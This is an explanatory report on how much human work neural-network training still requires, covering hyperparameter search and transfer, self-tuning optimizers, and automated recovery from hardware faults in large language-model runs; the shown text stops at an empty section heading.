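# How much human intervention the training of neural networks still needs

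## What counts as human intervention in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the process of finding useful values for them. A program adjusts the weights automatically. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a language model with about 379 billion weights, far more than any group of people could inspect, let alone choose. People decide what the program works on and with which settings, supply much of the material, step in when the process goes wrong, and judge the result. How much of this human work training still needs depends heavily on what one counts, and published counts differ a good deal in what they include.

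### How a network learns

A language model learns from text. The program takes a batch of it, and the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. A formula compares the predictions with the real text and turns the errors into a single number, the loss; the lower the loss, the better the predictions. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

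new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

That is one gradient step. Training the largest K2-Horizon model took 450,000 of these steps, each on about 34 million tokens. Real training programs refine the rule, for instance by averaging the gradient over recent steps, but the loop stays the same, and no person takes part in it.

The learning rate in the formula is a hyperparameter, a setting that a person or a program has to choose outside the learning process. The number of layers in the network, the size of each batch and the length of the run are also hyperparameters. If the learning rate is too high, the loss swings about or shoots up, and if it is too low, the run wastes computing time. The training program also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the training state from which the run can resume. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, so a crash would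 normally lose only a few hundred steps.

Language models go through this loop in stages. The first, pre-training, uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict a huge and varied body of text and picks up most of its knowledge there, but at this stage it only continues text. Post-training teaches it to answer questions or carry out tasks. In one method, the model imitates worked examples. In another, it attempts tasks, a verifier (a program that checks outcomes) scores each attempt, and training favours the attempts that succeeded. Throughout, developers evaluate the model on questions held back from its training.

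### Where people enter

Suppose six people at a health agency want an assistant that runs offline on a phone and answers nurses' questions in Swahili and English.

They first have to decide whether to train a model at all. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a project at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models. It attributes many failed projects to someone deciding to train a model that nobody needed. Our six look at existing models, find their medical Swahili weak, and go ahead. The phone's memory limits the model's size. They copy the basic design from a published model and test a few mixtures of web text, textbooks and dialogue on small trial models. All of this is deciding goals and settings, mostly before the main run begins.

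People also supply examples and judgements. Engineers write filters that discard junk from the web text. Nurses write example answers, and doctors mark the better of two replies from the assistant. Post-training can use these choices as a signal of what people prefer.

Human intervention includes correcting a training run and correcting the model it produces, and the skills involved have little in common. If the loss jumps during pre-training and stays high, an engineer might go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate. If the finished assistant later recommends adult doses of medicine for small children, the team might write new examples and train it further.

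People also have to review the results, because the loss alone is not enough to judge a model. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to predict, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable. So people choose tests, check that the scoring works, and read samples of the output. They often find problems that need further work. When the K2 Team merged several specialised versions of its largest model into one, evaluation showed that the merged model handled unfamiliar agent software badly, so the team added a last round of training on demonstrations to fix it.

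A single act can belong to more than one of these kinds of work. A doctor who rejects a model's answer is reviewing the model, and her rejection may later become a training example. Distinguishing deciding, supplying, correcting and reviewing is still useful, because a tool that automates one may leave the others unchanged or even add to them.

### Restarts and interventions

Hardware faults are normal in long training runs on large clusters. The K2 Team's software automatically relaunches a stopped run from its most recent valid checkpoint. The team therefore treats these restarts as routine and reserves the word "intervention" for "deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data, or code". This distinction is sensible because an automatic restart continues the same run without anyone changing how the model is trained.

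An intervention can take place even when nothing has broken. The K2 Team gave its largest model a new mixture of data after 210,000 steps, and under the team's own definition that is an intervention, just as a repair would be.

In a rollback, the run resumes from an older checkpoint and discards the steps taken since. An engineer who orders one changes what happens next, even if configuration, data and code stay the same, so the definition needs a fourth item, the run's course. If a monitoring program orders the same rollback, no person has intervened. Published counts do not always separate the two cases. The K2 Team sorts its rollbacks by how far the run went back, regardless of what triggered them, so its figure of 40 for the largest model's pre-training is not a count of human decisions.

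Restarting a run after a hardware failure does not count as intervention either, because a restart alone doesn't change the plan of the run. According to *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025), Meta's staff had to do this at least 35 times when training OPT, a language model released in 2022. They did by hand roughly what the K2 Team's software now does automatically.

Zhang and colleagues also built a control panel that lets a person alter a run without stopping it. People usually fix the hyperparameters in advance and then watch. With the panel, they can change the learning rate, swap in new data, return to a checkpoint or limit the size of the gradient while training continues. In one trial, an expert watched a small language model, GPT-2, as it trained, and lowered the learning rate when the loss began to oscillate. The model ended with a lower loss on held-out text than one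 trained on a fixed schedule. Zhang and colleagues concede that another expert might have acted differently. We also can't tell from one small model how often such changes would help. The panel accepts the same commands from an AI agent, a model that works through a task over many steps with tools. If an agent halves the learning rate, the run has still needed a mid-course change, but no person had to make it.

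### Training a system and approving its actions

"Human in the loop" describes two different arrangements. In one, people shape what the network learns, and their input ends up in its weights. Zhang and colleagues distinguish several versions of this arrangement by who is in charge. In active learning, the algorithm picks examples for people to label. In interactive machine learning, people may also correct the algorithm's predictions or adjust its inputs. In machine teaching, a human expert controls the order and structure of the lessons.

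In the other arrangement, people oversee a system that is already in use. A bank might let an AI agent prepare payments but hold each one until a clerk approves it. The clerk may approve thousands of payments without changing any of the model's weights. Her approvals reflect the bank's rules and how much risk it accepts, and are only indirect evidence of how much help the training needed, because the law may require approval even for a very reliable agent, while an unreliable one may run without any.

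The two arrangements overlap when a developer records how people use a deployed system and trains on the recordings. Zhang and colleagues did this with NeuralOS, a network that imitates a computer's screen as the user moves the mouse and types. Over 14 days, they collected 746 sequences from real users trying out a demonstration and used them as examples in a training process that was still running. Carmakers and robot builders do something similar when a driver or an operator takes over from the machine.

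### Measuring the human share

The simplest measure is the number of interventions per run. It counts a small change to the learning rate the same as a new body of data, and it falls whenever a team automates a response, even if the run is no more stable. Its worst fault is that it leaves out everything done before the final run starts, which is much of the work.

Hugging Face published figures for the computing time used to develop SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. The main pre-training run took 276,480 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Trial experiments and debugging took another 161,280, or 58% of the main run. There were more than 100 experiments, mostly "ablations", which are trial runs that change one thing and compare the result with a baseline. People had to devise and interpret each comparison, so the main run would have depended on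 human work even if nobody had intervened while it was running.

The imbalance at companies seems to be larger. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three developers' research computing spending that went to the final runs of released models: 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their total spending in stock-market filings, which developers rarely do. The estimates have wide error bars, and the rest of the spending covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Spending on computing also doesn't measure human labour. One of Hugging Face's standard ablations occupies eight processors for a day and a half, and nobody has to do anything for most of that time. Still, if around four-fifths or more of the spending falls outside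 the final run, a good part of the human judgement probably does too.

Hours of human work would be a more direct measure, but developers rarely publish them and instead comment on team size. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, Meta's large model of 2024. Alex Paino, who led machine learning for the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said redoing GPT-4 would take five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. Such headcounts leave out the people whose earlier work a team reuses. Paino said OpenAI had retrained a model of GPT-4's calibre, GPT-4o, with a much smaller group because it could reuse a lot of what the GPT-4.5 programme had produced.

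One of the few published figures in hours comes from building a dataset, not from a training run. *E2Edev* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can build whole software projects, had a model draft the requirements and tests for each project and people check the drafts. Checking and correcting took 3.5 hours per project on average, and half an hour for the quickest. These times cover only annotation and verification. They exclude an earlier trial in which five experts did the job by chatting with a language model, and the work of designing the new procedure after that approach proved slow and inconsistent.

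Counting labelled or corrected items is easier than timing people. In *E2Edev*, the annotators changed about a fifth of the requirements, half of the test cases and under a fifth of the test scripts. But counting only these corrections leaves out the work of reading the drafts that needed no change. A count of labels also gives a two-second click the same weight as an hour of a specialist's thought. And the count is zero for machine-written text, such as the roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens used in K2-Horizon's pre-training, even though engineers designed the pipelines that produced them.

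For AI agents, the natural measure is the share of tasks that needed human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks run by the company's own researchers that would take a person four to eight hours. "Intervention" here means steering an agent through its task, which is broader than changing a training run. The figure doesn't distinguish one brief hint from constant supervision, and it leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well be the ones where people struggled most.

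Any such share also depends on what counts as a task. Epoch AI, a research institute, argued in June 2026 that the standard American list of occupations is too vague to settle this, since the first duty it gives for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Its own scheme divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by this scheme, every category had grown between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. A share averaged over all tasks would hide that difference. OpenAI also reports 3.1 workdays of agent running time for each workday of human labour, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers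 the agents could replace.

An intervention rate is the number of times a person steps in per task, hour, training step or, for a driverless car, kilometre. Rates can be compared only if their units match. One training step covers 34 million tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model and about 20 million for the seven-billion-weight model in the same family, so equal rates per step would mean different rates per token. Rates also drop when the work gets easier or when people stop watching.

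Each of these measures misses some human work, so a fall in any one of them doesn't show that the work has gone away. For example, the K2 Team's loss monitor checks recent losses every half hour and returns the run to a checkpoint if they stay too high. This removes the work of watching the loss curve, but some of that work has moved to configuring the monitor. Engineers had to choose the loss values that trigger it, and must choose again if the run's normal range shifts. An engineer also still decides how far back to go when the run keeps failing at the same place. The same question applies to every method that replaces human labour in training: which work has it removed, which has it moved to another stage or to other people, and which remains?

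## Choosing the settings before a run

Before the health agency's six people can train anything, they have to fill in a configuration file with the learning rate, the batch size, the shape of the network and dozens of other values. These values are called hyperparameters, and the training loop won't improve any of them.

Most of the settings involve a compromise. A large batch gives a less noisy gradient and keeps more processors busy, but it also means fewer steps for a fixed amount of text. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, in the usual software by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. This stops the weights from growing without limit. It also affects how fast the network learns, because an update of a given size matters more to small weights than to large ones. For this reason, *Weight Decay may matter more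 than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a secondary learning rate. The architecture, meaning the number of layers, their width and how they connect, determines how much computation each step takes and how much the network can learn. It is the hardest choice to reverse, because weights trained for one architecture don't fit another.

The settings also interact, so a team that tunes them one at a time may find that later choices have made earlier ones unsuitable. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for AdamW, the most common optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes). The learning rate and the weight decay should both grow in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so a team that quadruples its batch size should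 double both.

With a tiny model, people can try combinations of settings until one works. But trying three learning rates, three batch sizes and three values of weight decay at full length takes 27 runs. Even for SmolLM3, which is small by current standards, those runs would take about 7.5 million GPU hours. When one run occupies a large cluster for months, even a second attempt may be impossible.

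### Automatic search

The simplest automatic method is grid search. A person lists a few values for each setting, and a program trains a model on every combination and picks the best. Five settings with four values each need 1,024 runs. Random search instead draws a random value for each setting from a range. This works better when only the learning rate matters much, because 16 random draws test 16 learning rates, while a four-by-four grid over two settings tests only four in the same number of runs. People still have to choose the ranges, the number of runs and the score used to pick the best model. They also choose whether to draw values evenly or on a logarithmic scale, which matters a lot for a setting whose best value could be 0.01 or 0.0001.

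Bayesian optimisation uses the finished trials to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model that estimates the score of each untried combination and how uncertain the estimate is, then tries a combination that looks promising or whose score is very uncertain. This usually wastes fewer trials. A person still defines the ranges and the score, and also has to accept or change the statistical model's assumption about how smoothly the score varies. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned a language model of 50 million weights with separate settings for 13 types of component, and found that slightly changing a value could make training diverge. These abrupt failures made random search very inefficient and can cause trouble for standard Bayesian optimisation, so the researchers used an evolutionary search, which makes small changes to good settings and keeps the changes that help.

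Many bad settings can be recognized early in training, so a program can save computing time by stopping those runs. Hyperband starts many short trials, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer and repeats. If it starts 81 trials and keeps a third each time, the number falls to 27, 9, 3 and finally 1, while the training given to each remaining trial triples every round. If a full run takes 81 units of computing time, the whole procedure takes at most 405, compared with 6,561 for running all the trials to the end. People set the lengths of the shortest and longest trials and the fraction to keep.

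Early results can mislead. Hyperband reduces this risk but can't remove it, by repeating the procedure with fewer trials that run longer at the start. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which Muon, a recent optimizer, did best on short runs but fell behind two others on longer ones, so a search that stopped the slower starters would have kept the wrong optimizer.

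Population-based training trains perhaps twenty copies of a model at the same time. At intervals, the program replaces the worst copies with duplicates of the best and slightly alters the duplicates' settings, so the settings change during the run. A person chooses the size of the population, the interval, the size of the alterations and the score that ranks the copies. Every copy is full size, so the method multiplies the computation by the size of the population and is poorly suited to the largest models.

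Architecture search applies similar ideas to the shape of the network. A program proposes designs, trains each one briefly or estimates its quality with weights taken from a larger shared network, and moves towards the designs that score well. It can only combine parts that people have chosen, such as certain types of layer and a range of widths. A team can also skip the search and copy a design known to work. For three of the *K2-Horizon* models, the K2 Team took the depth, width and attention layout from Qwen3, an existing model family. Any account of K2-Horizon's own settings therefore leaves out the human work that went into Qwen3's design.

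All of these methods reduce the number or length of trials. For large language models, running the trials on a much smaller model saves more.

### Tuning a small model instead

Copying the settings of a small model to a large one fails when the networks are set up in the standard way. Yang and colleagues (2022) showed this with simple image classifiers in *Tensor Programs V*. As they widened the network from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten, and the small network's best rate gave very bad results on the largest one. When they copied the settings of a translation model to one four times as wide, training diverged.

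Width affects different layers differently. Each output of a wide layer adds up contributions from many inputs. A gradient step changes all the weights in a coordinated way, so many small changes add up to a large one. The embeddings, which convert each input token into a list of numbers, change by about the same amount at any width. If an engineer lowers the learning rate far enough to keep the outputs of wide layers from changing too much, the embeddings hardly learn.

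The maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each type of layer its own learning rate and its own size of initial weights, so that all layers change at a similar speed whatever the width. For the Adam optimizer, from which AdamW derives, the hidden layers follow this rule:

hidden-layer rate at large width = rate at small width × (small width / large width)

The embeddings keep the original learning rate. A team sets up both models this way, tunes the small one and copies the resulting settings to the large one without tuning it.

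In their largest test, Yang and colleagues scaled a network from a width of 256 to 4,096, so the hidden layers' learning rate fell to a sixteenth. The small model had about 40 million weights, and the large one was a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They found the settings by random search on the small model, and tuning took 7% as much compute as pre-training the large one. The large model did better than the published version of the same size and about as well as one twice as large.

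Yang and colleagues report two flaws in their comparison. When they retrained the baseline, they mistakenly used a different form of attention, the mechanism that lets a network relate words to each other. Numerical problems had also made their own model diverge frequently, so they trained it with more precise arithmetic than the baseline. Some of the improvement may come from these differences rather than better settings. The figure for tuning compute doesn't depend on them, though, and it was the more important result because the size of the final model no longer had to determine how much compute tuning took.

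The method still left people with some work. Yang and colleagues counted weight decay among the settings that prevent overfitting, and they did not expect these settings to transfer, because the right amount depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data. They also warned that tuned settings might not carry over to different data or a different task. Our six people couldn't safely tune on English web text and then use the same settings to train on Swahili medical dialogue.

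### When the settings don't carry over

Yang and colleagues had also found that settings carried over between batch sizes and training lengths, at least within the range they tried. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that learning rates don't transfer in either case unless someone adjusts them. Under their rules, training on four times as much text with the same batch size calls for half the learning rate. With these corrections, they tuned their 50-million-weight model and applied the settings directly to a run with about 600 times the computing budget. The separate settings for each type of component made this larger run 1.32 times as fast as the best shared settings. While developing the method, they found that the version they had started from used the wrong scaling rule for one small constant in AdamW. The mistake was minor, but it made a thorough check of their implementation fail.

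Kosson and colleagues question why μP works. The method assumes that a layer's updates line up with its inputs much more closely than its existing weights do, and that this difference grows with width, so it gives wider layers a smaller learning rate. In measurements on language models, the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, a wide network needed updates as large, relative to its weights, as a narrow one did.

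A particular treatment of weight decay corrected this in practice. Late in training, the relative size of the updates depends on ηλ, the product of the learning rate and the weight-decay coefficient. When a network becomes m times as wide and μP divides the learning rate by m, multiplying the coefficient by m keeps the relative size of the updates the same. If the coefficient is left unchanged, as in the standard version of AdamW, the learning rate transfers poorly on longer runs. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP works mostly like a longer warm-up, a period of low learning rates at the start, and that an explicit warm-up can largely replace it. They compared the two treatments of weight decay on models of up to one billion weights, so the results may not hold for models a hundred times that size. But the comparison shows that a team can apply the published learning-rate rule correctly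 and still get a bad result because of another default in its software.

An alternative to μP is to keep the standard setup and predict how the best learning rate will change. A team measures the best rate on several small models, fits a curve and extends it to the large one. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare this fitting with transfer and doubt that transfer works as well at large scale as its wide use suggests. They also report that separate settings for each component underperform in large models, which is hard to reconcile with the speed-up that Mlodozeniec and colleagues measured. The two groups used different procedures and scales, so an engineer can't simply look up which result applies.

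The curve fitted to predict the best learning rate is usually a straight line on logarithmic axes, but *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) finds that the best rate for large models and datasets lies above that line. Fitting along the amount of data instead of the size of the model gave much better predictions. A run with the predicted rate needed only 2% more computing than one with the true best rate, and the fitting used less than 20% of the computing needed for a full-size sweep. That can still be a lot. If the sweep would consist of ten runs, the fitting could use nearly as much computing as two of them.

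### How the K2 Team chose its learning rates and batch size

The K2 Team used a fitted rule. It trained small dense models (models that use all their weights for every token) of several sizes with a range of learning rates, and found that the best rate fell roughly with the inverse square root of the model's size:

best learning rate ∝ N^(−1/2)

N is the number of active weights, which are those that the model uses for any one token, leaving out the input and output tables. From one model's rate, we can calculate the rate for another. The 3.7B model has 3.775 billion active weights and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. The 32B model has 32.213 billion, so the rule gives

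4 × 10⁻⁴ × √(3.775 / 32.213) ≈ 1.37 × 10⁻⁴

The team used 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, about a tenth more. The same calculation for the rest of the family gives these values:

| Model | Active weights (billions) | Rate from the rule (× 10⁻⁴) | Rate used (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.881 | 8.3 | 8 |
| 3.7B | 3.775 | starting point | 4 |
| 7B | 6.946 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 32B | 32.213 | 1.37 | 1.5 |
| 36B-A4B | 4.665 | 3.6 | 4 |
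| 375B-A23B | 23.590 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The close match is not evidence that the rule is right, because the team used the rule to choose the rates. Only a sweep at full size would show whether 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ was the best value for the 32B model, and the rule was meant to avoid such a sweep. The small models also all had the same ratio of training tokens to weights, while the final models did not. Four of the final models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, which is about 5,800 tokens per active weight for the 3.7B model and 680 for the 32B. The best learning rate also depends on the length of training, so the team was using the rule outside the conditions it was fitted to. If the finding that straight-line fits come out too low applies here, the flagship's rate is the most doubtful, because it is below even the rule's prediction.

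The two largest models in the table are sparse, meaning they contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and use only a few for each token. To see whether sparsity changes the best learning rate, the team trained small models with between 4 and 128 experts. The best rates ranged from about 3 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻² with no clear trend, and the sparsest model had the same best rate as a dense one. Batch size and training length varied along with the number of experts, which could have hidden a real effect. The team called the results noisy but took them as support for using a common starting rate.

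The team set weight decay indirectly, through the quantity τ = 1/(ηλT), where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and T is the number of steps. τ measures how far back the weights' effective memory reaches, as a fraction of the run. For the 32B model, with a weight decay of 0.06 and 1.1 million steps, τ is about 0.10. Someone who lowers the learning rate can raise the weight decay to keep τ the same, so they need to choose only one of the two values.

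The choice of batch size shows how much can depend on how a person reads ambiguous results. The team first aimed for about 67 million tokens per batch on its flagship model, close to the 63 million of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on a similar amount of text. To test this choice, it used three small 61-layer models, with widths of 512, 640 and 768, and compared a scaled-down version of the batch with one about half as large. It tried nine learning rates for each model and batch size, 54 runs in total, and kept the best rate for each.

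Halving the batch lowered the training loss at every width, by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%. The gains on held-out text were much smaller, at 1.1% for width 512 and 0.4% for width 768. At width 640, where the training loss had improved the most, the held-out loss was 0.1% higher with the smaller batch. The team halved the flagship's target batch size to 34 million tokens. This was reasonable, since the smaller batch never did noticeably worse. But three small models with inconsistent held-out results are weak evidence for choosing a setting for a run of 15 trillion tokens. Another team could have kept the larger batch based on the same results, which would have let it use more processors at once.

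### Optimizers that need less tuning

Another approach is to build an optimizer that works well with the same settings on every task. AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a self-tuning track that tests this. An entry must use a single configuration for all the tasks, apart from the batch size, which may vary so that each model fills the available memory. It may try different settings during training, but the time this takes counts toward its result. The score depends on how quickly the entry reaches a fixed quality target on each task compared with its competitors, and it gets no credit for a task if it misses the target.

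*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which had eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and the reconstruction of medical scans. An optimizer called Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track. It trained about 8% faster on average than the organisers' baseline and was the only entry to beat it. A second track allowed each entry five trials per task, with settings drawn from ranges its submitters had chosen. On the seven tasks that both completed, the self-tuning winner was about 10% faster than this track's baseline and used one machine instead of five. The best entry in the tuned track was about 24% faster still.

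Most training runs gradually lower the learning rate on a schedule that depends on how long the run will be. If our six people were given another month of computing time, they couldn't make good use of it on a run whose learning rate had already fallen close to zero. Schedule-Free AdamW avoids this problem by keeping a running average of the weights. It computes each gradient at a point between the latest weights and the average, and uses the average as the finished model. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations that a falling learning rate would otherwise suppress. Similarly, in all but its smallest model, the K2 Team held the learning rate at its peak until the end of pre-training and then averaged the last few checkpoints. With either method, people no longer have to fix the length of the run in advance, but they still have to choose the peak learning rate.

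A new round of results appeared in autumn 2026, with 13 entries and nine tasks, now including language modelling. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again with a score of 0.5679, where 1 would mean fastest on every task. The runner-up, nominally AdEMAMix, scored 0.5191, and the old baseline scored 0.4506. AdEMAMix adds a long-term memory of past gradients to AdamW, but this entry was set to phase in the memory over 500,000 steps, far more than any task needed, so it was in effect ordinary AdamW with well-chosen settings. Schedule-Free AdamW therefore had only a modest lead over a carefully tuned conventional optimizer.

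The winner met only six of the nine targets and missed the one for language modelling. A version of the same optimizer in another software framework reached the language-modelling target but missed others, which Kasimbeg and colleagues attributed to differences in speed between the frameworks. People also had to repair the algorithm between the two rounds. In the original version, some layers collected statistics with one set of weights but used them with another, which worsened its results on an image task. The repair made training on that task stable, but the optimizer still didn't reach the target.

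Other methods estimate the learning rate during training. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) tested two of these, Mechanic and Prodigy. They reached at most five of AlgoPerf's eight original targets, while Schedule-Free Adam reached seven. The comparison is only approximate because the Schedule-Free Adam figures came from the earlier competition, which used different hardware.

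A learned optimizer replaces the update formula with a small neural network. Its developers run many training jobs and adjust this network so that the jobs reach a low loss faster. The user then has no learning rate to set, but someone has to pay for those jobs and decide which kinds to include. VeLO, a learned optimizer that Google researchers released in 2022, took about 4,000 TPU-months to train (a TPU is Google's own AI processor). That much computing is worthwhile only if many people use the result on tasks similar to those it was trained on. None of the 13 entries in AlgoPerf's 2026 round was a learned optimizer. The closest was Lion, which finished eleventh and uses a formula found by an automatic search over possible programs.

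The self-tuning track also allows human tuning, as long as it isn't done separately for each task. Most entries rely on default values found by experiment. The version of AdEMAMix that really used its long-term memory got its settings from a search over 100 configurations on the same nine tasks, and it still came twelfth. Good settings for one task were often bad for another. When Kasimbeg and colleagues ran searches of this size for four optimizers, the best single configuration for NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, kept about 66% of its score with separate tuning for each task. Muon scored highest with separate tuning, but its best single configuration kept only 47% of that score.

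### What people still decide

Those searches also show how much depends on the ranges that people choose. About 70% of the configurations for NAdamW scored badly, compared with 1% for DiLoCo, an optimizer that combines ordinary steps with occasional larger corrections. The highest learning rate in the range for NAdamW was 500 times the lowest, but for DiLoCo's ordinary steps it was only about three times the lowest. Whoever set that narrow range had already excluded most of the bad values, which probably explains part of the gap, so DiLoCo may need more tuning than the 1% suggests. Kasimbeg and colleagues also point out that optimizers with more settings are at a disadvantage in this comparison.

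The choice of objective can also change which optimizer ranks best. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every AlgoPerf target 10% easier, the genuine AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second and the winner dropped to third. No search can settle whether the last 10% of quality is worth the extra time, because that depends on what the model is for. It might matter a great deal to a nurse who relies on the model for a dosage.

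Then someone has to design the small experiments and decide whether to trust the results. Before K2-Horizon, the K2 Team trained the 70-billion-weight model described in *K2-V2* (2025). A fitted rule gave a batch size of 1,136 sequences, and the team used 1,200 because that suited its hardware. For the learning rate, it looked at Meta's choice for Llama 3 70B and checked that this agreed with its own extrapolation. In tests on a 257-million-weight model, lowering the learning rate to zero worked slightly better than stopping at 10% of the peak. In the full run, however, progress stalled once the rate fell below 1% of the peak, and the team had to change the schedule during training.

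## Keeping a large run going through failures and loss spikes

The K2-V2 team changed its schedule because learning had slowed down, but the run was healthy. Two kinds of problem can stop a run altogether. In the first, a processor, a cable or a piece of software fails, and the program crashes or hangs. In the second, the machines all work but the loss jumps, and sometimes the weights have changed so badly that further training doesn't bring the loss back down. Software now handles most crashes and hangs, but engineers still intervene when the loss jumps.

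### One fault stops every processor

Each processor in a large run computes gradients for its own share of the batch. The processors must combine their results before any of them can take the next step, so if one of 16,000 GPUs fails, the rest have to wait.

A run on more processors therefore stops more often. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two clusters at Meta, found that jobs on 8 GPUs failed every 47.7 days on average, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours. This roughly matches the 8.9 hours we'd expect if machines fail independently, since 128 times as many GPUs should fail 128 times as often. At the same rate, our six people at the health agency could train on 16 GPUs for more than three weeks between failures, and could restart the run by hand with little effort.

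Recovery takes four steps: detect that the run has stopped, isolate the faulty machine and bring in a spare, reload the latest checkpoint, and resume. The run also loses whatever it did after that checkpoint. Roughly,

wasted share of time ≈ (half the checkpoint interval + recovery time) / time between failures

If a run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, fails every three hours and takes ten minutes to recover, each failure wastes an average of 15 minutes of work plus the recovery time. That is (15 + 10) / 180, or about 14% of the run's time. If recovery takes an hour because an engineer has to respond, the waste rises to about 42%. On a big cluster, the idle processors soon cost far more than the engineer, which is the main reason to automate recovery.

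### From OPT to Llama 3

People did much of this by hand for OPT. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two months of training the largest version, with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs. In each of at least 35 manual restarts, staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They replaced more than 100 machines in total. Zhang and colleagues estimated from the difference between these two numbers that software had restarted the run at least 70 more times. The estimate is rough because it assumes about one bad machine per restart. The manual restarts alone averaged one every day or two.

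Other runs had fewer faults. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week for a multilingual model of about the same size. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that hardware failed almost every week while an earlier model in the K2 series, with 65 billion weights, was training on 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare machines in addition to the 60 in use, so it could replace a broken one immediately and relaunch.

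Meta later trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during a 54-day period of the run. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Around 78% of the unexpected interruptions had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause. Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, and software handled the rest. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

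Llama 3 needed three manual repairs, compared with at least 35 for OPT, in about the same length of time and on a cluster sixteen times as large. The counts aren't quite comparable, because OPT's includes every manual restart and Llama 3's includes only "significant" interventions, which Meta doesn't define. But even if there were ten minor interventions for each significant one, software would still have handled over 90% of the unexpected stops. The count of three also leaves out planned interruptions, when operators changed the configuration or the dataset. Those are interventions in the K2 Team's sense, and better recovery software wouldn't remove them because nothing had failed.

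### Faults that leave no error message

A faulty machine is easy to isolate when it reports an error. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these explicit failures from implicit ones, in which a run hangs, slows down or produces impossible numbers without an error message. Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, once needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose a hang. In another case, it took more than eight hours of tests to find a GPU that was computing wrong results without reporting an error.

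ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, checks the machines every few seconds and removes one as soon as a reliable signal indicates that it is faulty. If a run crashes for no clear reason, ByteRobust first tests the machines. If they all pass, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the run. If the run fails again, it restores an earlier version of the engineers' code. If that doesn't help, it looks for a machine that computes wrong results.

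This search splits the machines into groups twice. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. ByteRobust first forms six groups of four neighbours and runs a shortened version of the job on each group. It then forms six new groups, putting together machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and repeats the test. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails in the first round and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails in the second, the faulty machine must be 13, the only one in both. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case.

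When a run hangs, ByteRobust compares what the processes on all the machines were doing and finds those that differ from the majority. It then removes the whole group of machines those processes belong to, typically eight, although only one or two are likely to be faulty. This wastes some healthy machines but keeps nearly 10,000 GPUs from standing idle during a diagnosis. After one hang, the system removed six machines and resumed training. While training continued, several days of testing traced the fault to defective cores in two of the six.

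In 19 large jobs, removing a machine after a real-time check resolved about 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and restoring older code resolved 9%. Only about 1% needed the search by groups. ByteRobust also saves a checkpoint at every step in the memory of other machines, so a failure loses hardly any training. This slows training by less than 1%. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

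Some faults remain slow to fix. ByteRobust took 93 seconds on average to locate the fault and restart training after the most common type of GPU error, but about 71 minutes when an invalid calculation made the loss "not a number". The standard diagnostic tool finds only 70% of the GPUs that compute wrong results without reporting an error.

### Restarts that engineers choose

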